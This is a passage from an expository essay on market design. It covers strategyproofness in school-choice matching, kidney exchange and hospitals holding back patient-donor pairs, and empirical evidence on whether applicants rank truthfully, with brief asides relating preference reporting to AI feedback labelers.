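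The city also used the lists to identify unpopular schools and close them. Strategyproofness guarantees that a student gets the best available seat by ranking schools honestly, but it does not cover closures, which affect many families at once. A family that wants to keep a school open therefore has some reason to rank it higher than it otherwise would. The temptation is probably slight, because one list among tens of thousands makes little difference.

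### How list limits weaken the guarantee

The proof that deferred acceptance is strategyproof assumes that students can list every school they would accept. Suppose the three students can list only two schools each. Student 3's honest list is B, then A. Both schools reject student 3 in favour of someone with higher priority, leaving student 3 unmatched. Student 3 would get C by listing B, then C.

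When students can list only one school each, deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism become the same rule. Each student applies once, each school takes the applicants with the highest priority, and rejected students have no second choice. Letting students list more schools reduces the problem, and if misreporting preferences can help a student under a longer limit, it can also help a student under a shorter one.

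New York's limit of 12 schools left most of the guarantee in place. Guillaume Haeringer and Flip Klijn proved that a student who likes no more schools than the limit allows can do no better than submit the true list. A student who likes more has to choose which to include, but can do no better than rank those in their true order. Between 22% and 30% of applicants listed 12 schools, so at most that share had to leave out schools they liked.

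Another rule gave some students a further reason to misreport their preferences. Students with reading scores in the top 2% were guaranteed a seat at certain programs, but only if they ranked one of them first.

The limit of 12 remained until the 2024 application season. *The DOE admissions change that doesn't get enough coverage*, a post on a New York parents' forum, describes how families used to worry about whether to use one of the 12 places on a backup program they didn't like. It now recommends listing 40 or 50 programs in order of preference. Expecting families to list that many may be optimistic. Chalkbeat (2024), an education news site, expected little change because many families already struggled to find 12 programs to list. CBS News reported that 12 was now the minimum.

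Longer lists also change the results for other people. A student with a longer list can keep applying when others would have run out of choices, and may displace someone. In *Rules, Choice, and Chance*, Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026) simulated minimum list lengths for New York, using artificial preference lists fitted to the city's published totals. In the simulations, longer lists left fewer students unmatched, but matched students were placed lower on their lists on average. The size of both effects varied widely between districts.

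### What truthfulness costs

Ties create another problem. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tara want places at schools P, Q and R, which have one seat each. P gives all three equal priority, and the lottery puts Rosa first, then Tara, then Sam.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's preferences | Q | P | R |
| Sam's preferences | P | Q | R |
| Tara's preferences | P | Q | R |
| P's order (by lottery) | Rosa | Tara | Sam |
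| Q's priorities | Sam | Rosa | Tara |
| R's priorities | Tara | Rosa | Sam |

Deferred acceptance assigns Rosa to P, Sam to Q and Tara to R. Rosa and Sam would like to swap. Tara also wants P, and the lottery put her ahead of Sam there, but the school gives them equal priority. The swap would help Rosa and Sam, leave Tara at R and violate no school's priorities.

Carrying out every harmless swap after deferred acceptance can reward a student for claiming to want a seat that she plans to trade. Suppose that Rosa's true order is Q, R, P. If she reports it, deferred acceptance sends her to R, Sam to Q and Tara to P. Tara has her first choice, so no harmless swap is available and Rosa stays at R. If Rosa instead reports Q, P, R, she gets P, swaps it with Sam and ends up at Q, her first choice.

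One mechanism dominates another if it never gives any student a worse result and sometimes gives a student a better one. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth proved that no strategyproof mechanism dominates deferred acceptance, however the district breaks ties.

To prove this, suppose that some strategyproof mechanism $\varphi$ dominated deferred acceptance. Then for some set of lists, $\varphi$ would give a student a school $\hat{s}$ that they prefer to their deferred acceptance result. Now let this student list only $\hat{s}$. Deferred acceptance must leave them unmatched, since otherwise they could have gained by submitting this short list instead of their original one.

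Deferred acceptance leaves a student who lists only $\hat{s}$ unmatched, and $\varphi$ must do the same. Every student whom deferred acceptance places also gets a place under $\varphi$, because $\varphi$ makes nobody worse off. If $\varphi$ placed additional students, it would fill a seat that deferred acceptance had left empty, but some student who wanted that seat would already have claimed it under deferred acceptance. So both mechanisms place the same students. A student who truly wants only $\hat{s}$ is therefore unmatched under $\varphi$ if they report honestly, but gets $\hat{s}$ if they submit the original, longer list. This contradicts the assumption that $\varphi$ is strategyproof.

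To measure how much students lost, the researchers ran 250 lotteries on the lists that New York's eighth-graders submitted in 2006–07. On average, about 1,500 students (1.9%) could have moved to a school they preferred without harming anyone or violating a real priority. If the city had also given up stability, about 4,300 more (5.5%) could have done better. But about 35,000 students would then have had a grievance, because a school they preferred had admitted someone it ranked lower. Many of these schools actively ranked their applicants, so they might have gone back to making private arrangements.

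In Boston, the same calculation for elementary schools found that about 6.5 of roughly 2,900 students could have gained. Giving up stability helped only 0.26 students on average. The paper suggests that preferences may follow a different pattern there because of geography, transport and the children's younger age. The same rule can evidently disadvantage noticeably more students in one city than in another.

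The New York figures, including the 1,500, also measure what students lose under the truthful rule only if families would submit the same lists under a manipulable one. The theorem gives reason to doubt that they would. Once families understood that strategic rankings could help them, they would probably change their lists, and the authors say that nobody yet knew how this would affect students' welfare.

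### The case for letting families strategise

A ranking shows that a family prefers one school to another, but not by how much. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009) argues that the Boston mechanism recovers some of this information. Families that badly want a popular school will risk ranking it first, while those that care less will rank a safer one first.

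Their example has three students and three schools. Each school has one seat and gives no student priority. The students all rank the schools in the same order, but they differ in how strongly they prefer one school to another.

| Value of a place | Students 1 and 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best school | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Middle school | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Worst school | 0 | 0 |

Under deferred acceptance, all three students submit the same list, and the lottery gives each an equal chance of every school, for an expected value of 1/3. Under the Boston mechanism, student 3 does best by ranking the middle school first, which guarantees a place worth 0.4. Students 1 and 2 then each have an even chance of the best school, which they value at 0.8, so their expected value is also 0.4. All three are better off than under deferred acceptance, but only because student 3 submitted a false ranking.

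The three economists prove a general version of the result for cases where all students rank the schools in the same order and the schools have no priorities. They also argue that naive families can benefit, because others' caution leaves them a better chance at the popular schools. Good schools may also become more open to outsiders, since families must give up their neighbourhood priority to aim for a school elsewhere. Some Boston parents had raised a similar complaint, and one objected at a public hearing that officials talked "as if strategizing is a dirty word". Seattle switched back from a version of deferred acceptance to a version of the Boston mechanism.

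The paper presents this result as a drawback of deferred acceptance to weigh, not a reason to reject it. The result rests on two demanding conditions, that families rank schools identically and that schools have no priorities. Families in Boston do tend to want the same schools. In the 2007–08 data, only 8 of 26 high schools were overdemanded, while about 22 would have been if preferences had been unrelated. But that is still some way from identical rankings, and Boston's schools do have priorities. The gains also depend on families correctly guessing how others will rank schools, and the Timilty figures suggest that many could not.

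There may be better ways to use strength of preference than returning to the old rule. The same three economists proposed letting students signal how much they want a school and using the signal only to break ties. According to Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, this does not harm the incentive to rank honestly. But Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that, in general, a rule that treats people alike cannot be both strategyproof and fully efficient once strength of preference counts.

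The objection also applies to AI feedback, because a labeler who picks the better of two responses does not report how much the difference matters to them. If a developer asks for that information and gives more weight to people who claim to care more, everyone has a reason to exaggerate.

### What honest ranking has not fixed

A strategyproof mechanism makes it safe for families to submit their true preferences, but they still have to work out what they prefer, and New York now offers more than 900 high school programs. Families also still compete for the same limited number of good seats.

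Part of the inequality comes from differences in what families know. Che and colleagues report that limited awareness of schools and mistaken beliefs about the chances of admission affect Black and Hispanic students in New York most. Families who underestimate the risk of going unmatched tend to list too few schools, and according to research that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues summarise, poorer families are more likely to do so. When the city first released lottery numbers to applicants in 2021, it explained little about what they meant. This probably favoured better-off families, who were better able to interpret them.

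*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study with the city's school system, describes the results in terms of "undermatching". A student undermatches if they did not apply to a program that would have admitted them, scores higher on some measure of quality, and is no further from home. Black, Hispanic and low-income students undermatch disproportionately, and the gaps are largest among students with the strongest applications. Deferred acceptance cannot correct this, because it considers students only for the programs on their lists.

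Other students have few good programs to list. The researchers and the city agreed to define high-performing schools by graduation rates, college readiness and safety. About 16% of high schools meet that definition, and they have 22% of the seats. How many of their programs a student can realistically get into depends heavily on neighbourhood and income.

Since the 2024–25 season, the city has shown applicants whether their chance at each program is high, medium or low, where high means at least 99%. In a randomised trial the following year, Chiang and colleagues sent some students a personal list of nearby, high-performing programs where their chance was high. Of the 444 students who received a list, 16.4% ranked at least one of the recommended programs, while 10.5% of the 822 students in a control group ranked a program that would have been recommended to them. Such programs admitted 5.6%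 of the students who received a list and 3.3% of the control group, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

Giving such advice to everyone is harder. In the researchers' simulations, recommending every suitable program to every eligible student sent too many applicants to the same places, so some students who had been told they were almost certain to get an offer were rejected. Students with the fewest good programs within reach were hurt most. For the trial, the researchers therefore limited how many students were recommended each program, and no student in the trial was rejected by a program on their list.

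## Kidney exchange and the hospitals that hold patients back

Kidney exchange matches patients with donors mainly by blood tests rather than rankings, so patients have little to misreport. But hospitals decide which of their patients to enter, and many hold back the ones who are easiest to match.

The best treatment for kidney failure is a transplant. Healthy people have two kidneys and can live well with one, so a relative or friend can donate. According to Roth, American hospitals transplanted 19,636 kidneys from deceased donors in 2022 and 5,864 from living ones. That year, 4,423 people on the waiting list for a deceased donor's kidney died, and another 4,396 became too sick for a transplant. Nearly every country forbids paying for kidneys, so raising the price cannot attract more donors.

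### Swaps and chains

Many patients know someone who would give them a kidney, but the patient's body would reject it. One reason is blood type. Type O donors can give to patients of any blood type, type A donors to patients with type A or AB, type B donors to patients with type B or AB, and type AB donors only to AB patients, so type O patients can accept only type O kidneys. Patients may also have antibodies that would attack the donor's tissue, and highly sensitised patients have them against most donors.

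Suppose Nina and Omar each need a kidney, and Nina's husband and Omar's sister are willing to donate. Nina has type A blood and her husband has type B, while Omar has type B and his sister has type A. Neither donor can give to their own patient, but in a two-way exchange, Nina's husband gives to Omar and Omar's sister gives to Nina. In a three-way exchange, donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3 and donor 3 to patient 1. Surgeons normally perform all the operations at the same time, because a donor could otherwise back out once their own patient had a kidney. A two-way exchange therefore needs four operating rooms, and a three-way exchange needs six.

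A chain starts with an unpaired donor, who offers a kidney to a stranger. The kidney goes to a patient in an incompatible pair, that patient's donor gives to the next pair, and so on. Each patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one, so the operations can be weeks or months apart. If a donor backs out, the chain ends early, but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. *Minimalist Market Design* cites a study of 344 chains run by the National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange platform, between 2008 and May 2016. Donors backed out in only 20 of them. Chains produced about 90% of the registry's transplants in that period.

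### From top trading cycles to short exchanges

In 2003 Roth, Sönmez and the economist Utku Ünver proposed a system for organising exchanges on a large scale. They based it on top trading cycles, an algorithm Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf had published in 1974. Sönmez and Atila Abdulkadiroğlu had already adapted the algorithm to campus housing, where some students have a room they may keep or trade, a position similar to that of a patient with a willing donor. The version for schools was the other strategyproof rule Boston considered before it chose deferred acceptance.

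Each patient points to the donor whose kidney they want most. When the pointers form a closed loop, the patients in it trade donors and leave. The others then point to their favourite among the donors who remain. Here is an example with five pairs.

| Patient | Points to in round 1 | Points to in round 2 | Gets a kidney from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Donor 2 | – | Donor 2 |
| 2 | Donor 1 | – | Donor 1 |
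| 3 | Donor 1 | Donor 4 | Donor 4 |
| 4 | Donor 2 | Donor 5 | Donor 5 |
| 5 | Donor 3 | Donor 3 | Donor 3 |

Patients 1 and 2 form a loop in the first round. Patients 3, 4 and 5 form one in the second.

Patient 3 wanted donor 1's kidney, but no list would have secured it, because patients 1 and 2 would have pointed to each other whatever patient 3 did. Patient 3 also lost nothing by trying for it, because anyone who points to donor 3 keeps doing so until patient 3 leaves, just as patient 5 kept pointing to donor 3 here. For these reasons the algorithm is strategyproof, as Roth proved in 1982.

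The algorithm was not used as designed. Francis Delmonico, the New England transplant surgeon who became the economists' main partner, had three reservations. He didn't want to include list exchanges, in which a donor gives to someone on the waiting list and the donor's own patient moves up that list. These exchanges tend to take type O kidneys from the list and return other types, which hurts type O patients who have no donor. He also thought New England's hospitals could manage only two-way exchanges, while top trading cycles can produce loops of any length. Finally, he thought patients should not rank compatible kidneys, because only compatibility mattered to him.

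The three economists published a second model in 2005 to meet these objections. Its rule goes through the patients in order of priority and keeps each one it can match without losing anyone it has already kept. When only two-way exchanges are possible, the rule also produces the most transplants, so putting some patients first does not reduce the total. The New England Program for Kidney Exchange, which the economists founded with Delmonico and another doctor, used this approach.

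Three-way exchanges came back after Ünver's software, running on the program's data, found one more transplant than he and Sönmez had thought possible. Suppose an AB patient has an O donor but can't take the kidney because of antibodies, an O patient has an A donor, and an A patient has an AB donor. Two-way exchanges can help only two of these patients. In a three-way exchange, each donor gives to the patient with the same blood type, and all three get kidneys. In the economists' simulations, allowing exchanges among more than two pairs raised the number of transplants by about 30% in pools of 25 pairs and 20% in pools of 100.

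Dropping the rankings also left patients with compatible donors no reason to take part. Under top trading cycles, they might join in the hope of a better kidney, for example from someone younger, but a system without rankings treats all compatible kidneys as equally good. Most programs now admit only incompatible pairs. Sönmez and his co-authors estimate that including pairs with compatible blood types could increase the number of exchange transplants in the United States by as much as 160%.

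### The optimisation problem

Platforms now use software to choose the best set of exchanges and chains. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, set out the problem that the National Kidney Registry solves every day. Let $x_{jk}=1$ if donor $k$ gives to patient $j$, and 0 otherwise. Let $c_{jk}=1$ if that transplant is medically possible and acceptable to the patient, and let $w_{jk}$ be the weight the platform gives it. The registry chooses the transplants that maximise

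$$\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,c_{jk}\,x_{jk}$$

under four conditions. No patient receives more than one kidney, and no donor gives more than one:

$$\sum_k x_{jk}\le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j x_{jk}\le 1$$

If patient $j$ and donor $k$ are a pair, the donor gives only if the patient receives:

$$\sum_{j'} x_{j'k}\;\le\;\sum_{k'} x_{jk'}$$

Finally, no closed loop contains more than three pairs. Unpaired donors have no patient of their own, so the third condition doesn't apply to them, and they can start chains.

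The registry's weights favour patients and donors who are hard to match, but they usually only break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants. The people who run a platform could also set weights to reflect their view of which patients should come first.

A computer can quickly find the best set of two-way exchanges, even in a large pool. If three-way exchanges are also allowed, but nothing longer, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In 2007 the computer scientists David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm published an algorithm designed for large pools, and the American national pilot program adopted it. Agarwal and colleagues, who simulated the registry's operations, first solved the problem without limiting the length of exchange loops, then added rules against long loops and solved it again.

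The computer's best solution is only a proposal. Doctors and patients have to accept each transplant, and laboratories run further blood tests. The simulation fitted the registry's records best when each stage took two weeks and stopped one proposed transplant in five.

### What patients and hospitals report

Most of the data consists of blood types, tissue types and antibodies, which a laboratory can check. The designers originally worried that surgeons might distort this information to help their own patients. By 2014, however, testing was more standardised, and some programs used a central laboratory. Ashlagi and Roth (2014) note in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* that the reporting of blood tests was no longer treated in practice as an incentive problem.

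Patients and their doctors can still use their judgement to set minimum standards for a donor or refuse a particular kidney. But under the 2005 rule for two-way exchanges, patients who rule out a kidney they would accept can only hurt their chances of a transplant.

Kidney exchange is therefore weak evidence that a well-designed rule can get people to report their true preferences, because it relies mostly on facts that someone else can verify, such as laboratory results. There is no comparable test for which of two chatbot responses a labeler thinks is better.

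Hospitals can still leave patients out of an exchange. A blood test shows whether two people are compatible, but it can't show whether a hospital has patient-donor pairs it never entered. When exchange began, most swaps took place inside one hospital or a close network of hospitals. As platforms grew to cover many hospitals, each with its own patients to look after, hospitals became the strategic players.

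Suppose hospital A has two pairs, a1 and a2, and hospital B has b1 and b2. Only neighbours in this line can exchange kidneys:

b1 – a1 – a2 – b2

If both hospitals enter all their pairs, the platform matches a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, and all four patients get transplants. If hospital A instead matches a1 with a2 itself, its two patients still get transplants, but hospital B's two patients are left waiting.

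In this example, hospital A's only reason to hold back its pairs is convenience. In other cases, it would get fewer transplants by sharing them. Suppose A's two pairs could exchange with each other, but one of them could also join a three-way exchange with two of B's pairs. A platform that maximises transplants would choose the three-way exchange, and A would get one transplant instead of two.

### Can a platform make it safe to share?

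A platform could promise each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. Economists call such an outcome individually rational. The promise does not make it best for a hospital to enter all its patients, as a longer line of pairs shows:

a1 – b1 – b2 – a2 – a3 – a4 – b3

Again, only neighbours can exchange. At most six of the seven patients can get kidneys, so a rule that maximises transplants must leave one out.

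If the rule leaves out one of A's patients, hospital A can match a3 with a4 itself and enter only a1 and a2. The platform's best option is then to match a1 with b1 and b2 with a2, so all four of A's patients get kidneys. If the rule leaves out one of B's patients, hospital B can match b1 with b2 itself and enter only b3. The platform then matches a2 with a3 and a4 with b3, so all three of B's patients get kidneys. Whichever hospital loses out under full sharing can therefore gain by holding pairs back, even though full sharing already gave it at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. So no rule that always maximises transplants can be strategyproof for hospitals. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver had reached this conclusion in unpublished notes in 2007.

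Ashlagi and Roth asked how many transplants would be lost by keeping the more modest promise. In the worst case, when exchanges can include up to three pairs, keeping it can cut the number of transplants by half. But the worst case seems to be very unusual. In simulations with 16 hospitals and about ten pairs at each, a platform that kept the promise arranged 88.1 transplants on average, compared with 88.8 for one that ignored it.

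They also proved that few transplants are lost in almost every large pool, provided that no single hospital is too big. In their simulations, hospitals with 70 pairs were still small enough. Most of the remaining loss comes from pairs like the AB patient with an O donor in the earlier example. These pairs, only about 1% of the total, can make three-way exchanges possible, so a transplant is lost when a hospital uses one in a two-way exchange among its own pairs.

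Ashlagi and Roth proposed a bonus system, which they compare to frequent flyer programs, to encourage hospitals to enter all their patients and donors. They proved that, in a large market, a hospital can gain very little by withholding pairs if the other hospitals enter all of theirs. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, which would have to hold whatever the other hospitals did. The proof also treats exchange as a single event and assumes hospitals care only about their own patients. Agarwal and colleagues argue that such rewards may work less well on a real platform, where patients and donors arrive over time.

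### How much holding back costs

Agarwal and colleagues combined government records of every American kidney transplant between January 2008 and early December 2014 with the private records of the three largest exchange platforms. The records were anonymous, so the researchers linked them by date, place, blood type and tissue type. They found that 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital and outside the three platforms. Only 41% of the hospitals that performed exchanges used the National Kidney Registry, and these hospitals arranged 59% of their exchange transplants through it.

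Hospitals also made poor use of scarce type O kidneys when they matched their own patients. Type O patients can't accept any other kind. In exchanges within hospitals, 22.8% of type O donors gave to patients with another blood type, compared with 6.5% at the registry. These transplants are the only option for some highly sensitised patients, who received about half of them at the registry but almost none within hospitals.

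A simple model with only two blood types explains why this matters. Write $q_{A\text{–}O}$ for the number of pairs with a type A patient and a type O donor, and so on. In a large pool where O–A pairs outnumber A–O pairs, the number of possible transplants is

$$2\,q_{A\text{–}O} + q_{A\text{–}A} + q_{O\text{–}O} + 0\cdot q_{O\text{–}A}$$

Each A–O pair adds two transplants, one for its own patient and one for the patient in an O–A pair that would otherwise go unmatched. An additional O–A pair adds none, because it only joins the queue of pairs waiting for a match.

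Platforms didn't reward hospitals for this difference. A hospital with two A–O pairs could match them with each other and perform two transplants. If it entered both in the registry, each patient had about an 80% chance of a match, so the hospital could expect only 1.6 transplants. A hospital that cared only about its own patients would therefore have matched these pairs internally, even though entering them would have produced four transplants across all hospitals in the simple model, or just under three by the researchers' more realistic estimates.

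Costs and paperwork also discouraged hospitals. The registry charged them about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and they had to pay for extra tests and coordinate with other hospitals. These costs are small compared with the benefit of a transplant, which the paper puts at more than $1 million, but most of that benefit goes to patients and insurers. Fixed costs would explain why small hospitals were the least likely to join, even though they had the fewest chances to match patients on their own.

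To estimate the total loss, the researchers simulated how many transplants a pool can produce for each donor who joins it.

| Pool | Donors a year | Transplants per donor |
|---|---|---|
| Median hospital | 9 | 0.16 |
| Hospital at the 90th percentile | 27 | 0.29 |
| Largest single-hospital program | 109 | 0.42 |
| National Kidney Registry | about 500 | 0.51 |

If every exchange had been as productive as the registry's, there would have been about 500 more transplants a year, on top of the roughly 800 that took place. A more cautious estimate, which accounts for the many hospitals that already used a platform for some patients, is 240 more. The gain is between 30% and 63%.

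The evidence that hospitals waste opportunities is strong, but the size of the loss is much less certain because these figures depend on a good deal of modelling. The researchers couldn't see which patients and donors each hospital had available, so they inferred the size of its pool from the number of transplants it performed. The clearest waste in the records, type O kidneys that went to patients with other blood types, accounts for only about 250 lost transplants over the seven years. One of the researchers, Itai Ashlagi, wrote matching software for several platforms, which gave the team unusually detailed knowledge but also some stake in the subject.

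Many hospitals thus joined a kidney exchange platform but still arranged many of their exchanges elsewhere. A hospital with two suitable patient-donor pairs can arrange an exchange on its own, whereas a private deal in the residency match requires a doctor and a hospital to agree.

### Points, subsidies and mandates

Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms keep a points account for each hospital. A hospital would earn points according to how many extra transplants its patients and donors make possible, and spend one point each time one of its own patients gets a transplant. Its balance could not fall too far below zero. The platform would award points only when it used a pair or donor, because hospitals could otherwise earn points by entering people who never intended to take part.

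For example, a pair with a type O donor and a patient who has another blood type and few antibodies adds about 1.34 transplants and has an 80% chance of a match. When the pair was matched, the hospital would earn $1.34/0.80\approx1.7$ points, spend one on its own patient, and finish about 0.7 points ahead. A hard-to-match pair, such as a type O patient with a type A donor, adds about 0.05 transplants and has a 36% chance of a match. The hospital would earn about 0.1 points for matching it and finish about 0.9 behind. Under the existing rules, a hospital got no extra reward for entering the pair that was more useful to others.

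Points would address only part of the problem. The researchers estimate that better rewards alone would lead to 55 to 120 more transplants a year, under plausible assumptions about how strongly hospitals respond. Most of the loss seems to come from hospitals put off by costs, so the paper also recommends that insurers subsidise exchange through the platforms. After the period the data cover, the registry began experimenting with rewards for easily matched pairs, apparently without basing them on the number of extra transplants.

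Governments could instead require hospitals to use a national platform, as Britain, the Netherlands and Canada do. But a badly enforced mandate could backfire. Suppose a hospital can match 30% of its pairs alone, a platform can match 50%, and the hospital values each transplant at $50,000. Without a mandate, the hospital will use the platform if entering a pair costs less than $10,000. If the government bans exchanges within hospitals, the hospital will use the platform at any cost up to $25,000 per pair. Above that, it will stop doing exchanges, and patients it could have matched on its own will go without a transplant.

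The country could do nearly as well with two or three large platforms as with one, because the simulations suggest that a platform twice the size of the registry would produce only slightly more transplants per donor. Competition has also produced useful ideas. The Alliance for Paired Donation and the National Kidney Registry adopted chains in which the operations take place at different times, which the New England program never did. New England's program stopped in 2011 after 83 exchange transplants, and a national pilot run by the United Network for Organ Sharing took over its work.

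Kamada, Kojima and Matsushita (2025), in *The Walras-Bowley Lecture*, describe a similar problem in schools, daycare and foster care, where separate local systems cannot easily share places. They simulated a partial merger of daycare admissions in Tokyo, in which each ward had to take in as many children from other wards as it sent out. This achieved about 40% of the benefit of a full merger. Like a points account, this rule reassures participants that they won't give more than they get back.

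### Kidney exchange today

Only 31 Americans received a kidney through an exchange between 2000 and 2003. In 2023, 1,283 did, which was a record at the time, and the total since 2000 had passed 13,000 by December 2024. *Minimalist Market Design* cites an estimate that 64% of these transplants would not have happened without kidney exchange. The worldwide total was then more than 20,000. The monograph gives these figures for other countries:

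| Country | How it organises exchange | Exchange transplants |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | One national scheme, with a matching run every three months | 670 from April 2020 to March 2024; the 2,000th in September 2024 |
| Canada | One national program, with a run every four months | The 1,000th in May 2023 |
| Australia and New Zealand | A joint program since 2019 | More than 400 |
| Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden | A joint program since 2019 | 82 by September 2024 |
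| Turkey | Separate hospital programs | 2,067 from 2012 to 2023 |
| India | Separate hospital programs | 539 at one centre in Ahmedabad from 2000 to March 2024 |

Local law and custom shape what each program can do. Turkey and India prohibit donation to strangers, so neither can start chains with unpaired donors. Hospitals in India often spread an exchange over several days, and the Ahmedabad centre has completed one with ten pairs. In Britain, almost two-thirds of the exchange transplants between 2020 and 2024 came from chains of two or three patients.

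The United States still has several private platforms alongside hospitals' own programs. In 2014 the National Kidney Registry arranged a third of all exchange transplants, more than five times as many as the alliance and the national pilot combined. The alliance has since narrowed the gap. It is less clear how many hospitals still match patients on their own, and Roth used the 2014 figures when he described the problem in December 2023.

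A single national scheme does not guarantee more transplants. Britain, which has one, performed about 2.5 exchange transplants per million people a year over nearly the same period in which the United States, where exchange is fragmented, performed about 3.3 (2020 to 2023). The two countries differ in many other ways, including how many patients find a living donor, so the comparison doesn't refute the case against fragmentation. But it suggests that how many people receive a kidney depends on more than getting hospitals to share their patients.

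## Whether people report truthfully when it is in their interest

Unlike a patient's blood type, a ranking of schools or residency programs can't be verified. A strategyproof mechanism gives applicants no reason to submit a false ranking, but they may not know this, believe it or act on it. Most studies of how people behave under such mechanisms have found that at least one participant in ten submits a ranking that can't be honest, and in one experiment more than half did.

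### Cash in place of schools

To recognise a false ranking, researchers have to know the true one. Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School choice*, set the true rankings themselves by paying participants different amounts for seats at different schools. In 2002 they recruited 432 students at the University of Michigan, who competed in groups of 36 for seats at seven imaginary schools. In one version, students earned $16 for a seat at their true first choice and $2 for a seat at their last. Under the two strategyproof rules, each student was sure of a seat at one "district school". Students saw only their own payoffs, had 15 minutes with the instructions and submitted one list, and nobody told them which strategy was best.

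Half of the groups had payoffs designed to resemble real preferences, with two small schools that most students wanted, and the other half had random payoffs. The table gives the share of students who ranked the schools honestly.

| Mechanism | Realistic payoffs | Random payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Deferred acceptance | 72.2% | 55.6% |
| Top trading cycles | 50.0% | 43.1% |

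With realistic payoffs, honest lists were five times as common under deferred acceptance as under the Boston mechanism, where misreporting often helps. But across both versions of the experiment, about 36% of students misreported under deferred acceptance and 53% under top trading cycles, although doing so could only hurt them. The test was also lenient, because under these two rules a list counted as honest if it was correct down to the district school. Students whose district school was also their favourite all ranked honestly.

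Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles are strategyproof in exactly the same sense, so strategyproofness can't explain why rates of truthful reporting differ between them. The difference isn't stable either. *School choice under complete information* (Chen, Liang and Sönmez, 2016) repeated the realistic version of the experiment with students who knew everyone's payoffs, and they reported truthfully more often under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance.

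More people can report truthfully under a rule that is not strategyproof than under one that is. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance identifies applicants who held a place temporarily, caused someone else's rejection and then lost the place anyway, and it reruns deferred acceptance without those applications. This makes some applicants better off, but applicants can occasionally gain by submitting a false list. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) summarises a laboratory experiment in which 65% to 70% of people ranked honestly under this rule, compared with 45% to 55% under ordinary deferred acceptance.

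### When careers and tuition depend on the list

Applicants for medical residencies have more at stake than students in a laboratory experiment, who have little time, nobody to ask and only a few dollars to gain or lose. The applicants' careers are at stake, and they have months to prepare and plenty of advice, including a website with instructions to rank honestly.

Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students from 23 American medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their lists but before they knew the results. Of those who had ranked at least two programs, 17% said their list was not their true order of preference, but only 5% said they had been strategic. Most of the others in that 17% gave reasons such as a partner's job or a location, so they may have ranked honestly and taken "preferences" to mean something narrower. The 5%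 is therefore the better estimate of how many misunderstood their incentives, though some students may not have wanted to admit being strategic.

*An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) reports a 2017 experiment with 1,714 students from 25 medical schools. Days after the deadline for the real match, the students ranked five imaginary programs, each worth a gift card of between $7.50 and $50. They were told that the standard algorithm from the residency match would assign the places. Everyone had some chance at every program, so any list that wasn't in order of value lowered the student's expected earnings.

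Even so, 23.3% submitted such a list. Most of them put the programs in the wrong order, and the rest left some out. Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for those who ranked honestly. Part of this difference arose because the researchers had given each student a random test score, and students with low scores both earned less and misreported more. Behavior in the experiment does seem to be related to behavior in the real match. Among students who said they had misreported in the match, 33.0% also did so in the experiment, compared with 22.6% of the others.

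The best evidence from real preference lists comes from Israel, where graduate programs in psychology adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programs offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships for master's students were worth between about $2,070 and $23,300 a year, came with no conditions and were prestigious. Programs never saw the lists, so applicants had no obvious reason to rank the place without the scholarship higher.

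Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, found that 137 of the 704 lists they could check (19.5%) either ranked a program's unfunded place above its funded one or left out the funded one. Every email from the system had advised applicants to rank honestly, and the system showed a warning when someone listed only one of the two. The true rate of misreporting is probably higher, since this test can't detect applicants who ranked a program first that wasn't their favorite.

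Few of these applicants lost anything. The researchers reran the match after moving each funded place just above its unfunded counterpart, and three applicants gained a scholarship. When they moved the funded places to the top of the list instead, ten did. Most of the others would not have won a scholarship whatever list they submitted.

Hungary's college admissions also use deferred acceptance, and mistakes there cost more. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) reports that 11% of applicants passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. This changed the result for between 12.3% and 18.7% of them, or between 1% and 2% of all applicants, at an average cost of $6,600.

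### Who misreports, and why

In both the United States and Israel, the applicants least likely to get what they want misreport most. Israeli applicants whom no program had ranked were more than twice as likely to pass up funding on their lists as those whom some program had ranked. American students with higher scores on medical school entrance tests ranked the gift cards more accurately. The differences between men and women are less consistent. Men were more likely than women to say they had been strategic in the 2012 survey (7% against 4%), but women misreported more often in the gift-card experiment, by eight percentage points.

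These mistakes do not always favour the better-off. *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2017) found that the costly ones moved tuition waivers from richer students to poorer ones, presumably because families who could afford tuition were more careless about the waiver. In the gift-card experiment, the well advised and the overconfident were among those who stood to gain from others' errors. A strategyproof rule therefore doesn't completely level the playing field, though Boston's superintendent had hoped it would.

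Misunderstanding explains much of this. In a survey after the first Israeli match, 18% of respondents thought there was a strategic advantage in ranking programs where they had a better chance, although the question included a reminder that the organisers had made clear there was none. Most of them couldn't explain what the advantage was. In the gift-card experiment, students who did better on a test of logical reasoning were more likely to rank honestly, and so were those who had taken advice from the match's website. Advice from fellow students made no difference once the researchers controlled for other factors.

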